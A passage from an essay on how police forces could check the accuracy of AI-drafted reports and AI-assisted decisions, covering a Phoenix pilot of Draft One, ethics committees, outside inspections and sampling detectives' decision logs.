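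The randomised trial of AI-drafted reports, which found no significant time saving, is better evidence than one demonstration, but it did not measure accuracy. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) describes a pilot of Draft One that Phoenix police are running until 31 December 2026. Every draft in the pilot contains a planted error. The department's published list of planned measures includes overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend on reports, but not mistakes in the finished reports. The pilot could therefore find that the program saves time without establishing that it is safe.

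To measure accuracy, the department could have someone outside the unit compare 100 signed reports with their recordings. At an hour per report, this would take only about two and a half weeks. Doing the same for 100 reports written without AI would show whether the program had made reports more or less accurate. The department could then choose between careful and quick checking based on how many errors each leaves, a figure no police force seems to have published.

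Training has had little testing of this kind either. Police could give trained and untrained officers the same drafts with hidden errors and compare how many each group catches. This seems worth doing before giving 5,000 officers an hour's course, which would take 5,000 hours of police time.

### People outside the investigation

Ethics committees can examine a tool before a force adopts it. West Midlands Police has had an independent committee to advise on its data projects since 2019. In 2020 the developers of a tool for predicting serious violence found a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was. The committee then considered the tool, and the force did not put it into use. A committee can make it harder for a force to carry on after such an error is found, but it can only examine what the force brings to it, and officers are unlikely to consult it before making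 an unauthorised Copilot search. There seems to be no study of whether forces with such committees make fewer mistakes with AI.

Outsiders did more once something had gone wrong. Inspectors collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people about the Maccabi ban, and during this work the chief constable learned where the West Ham match had come from. Gibson's appeal brought the officer's prompt before senior judges. In Derbyshire, an internal review of the senior detective's AI use led to the referral, and the watchdog then decided to investigate independently. These methods are slow and expensive, and they reach only cases where somebody already suspects a problem.

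A force could look for problems sooner by sampling decision logs. Each month, a reviewer from another team could pick 20 recent entries and ask the detectives to explain them before rereading the file. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. Detectives forget, so a poor answer would prove nothing by itself. But a detective who arrested Cole because he might otherwise have got rid of the knife should remember that worry, while one who copied the reason from a chatbot may not know it is in the log.
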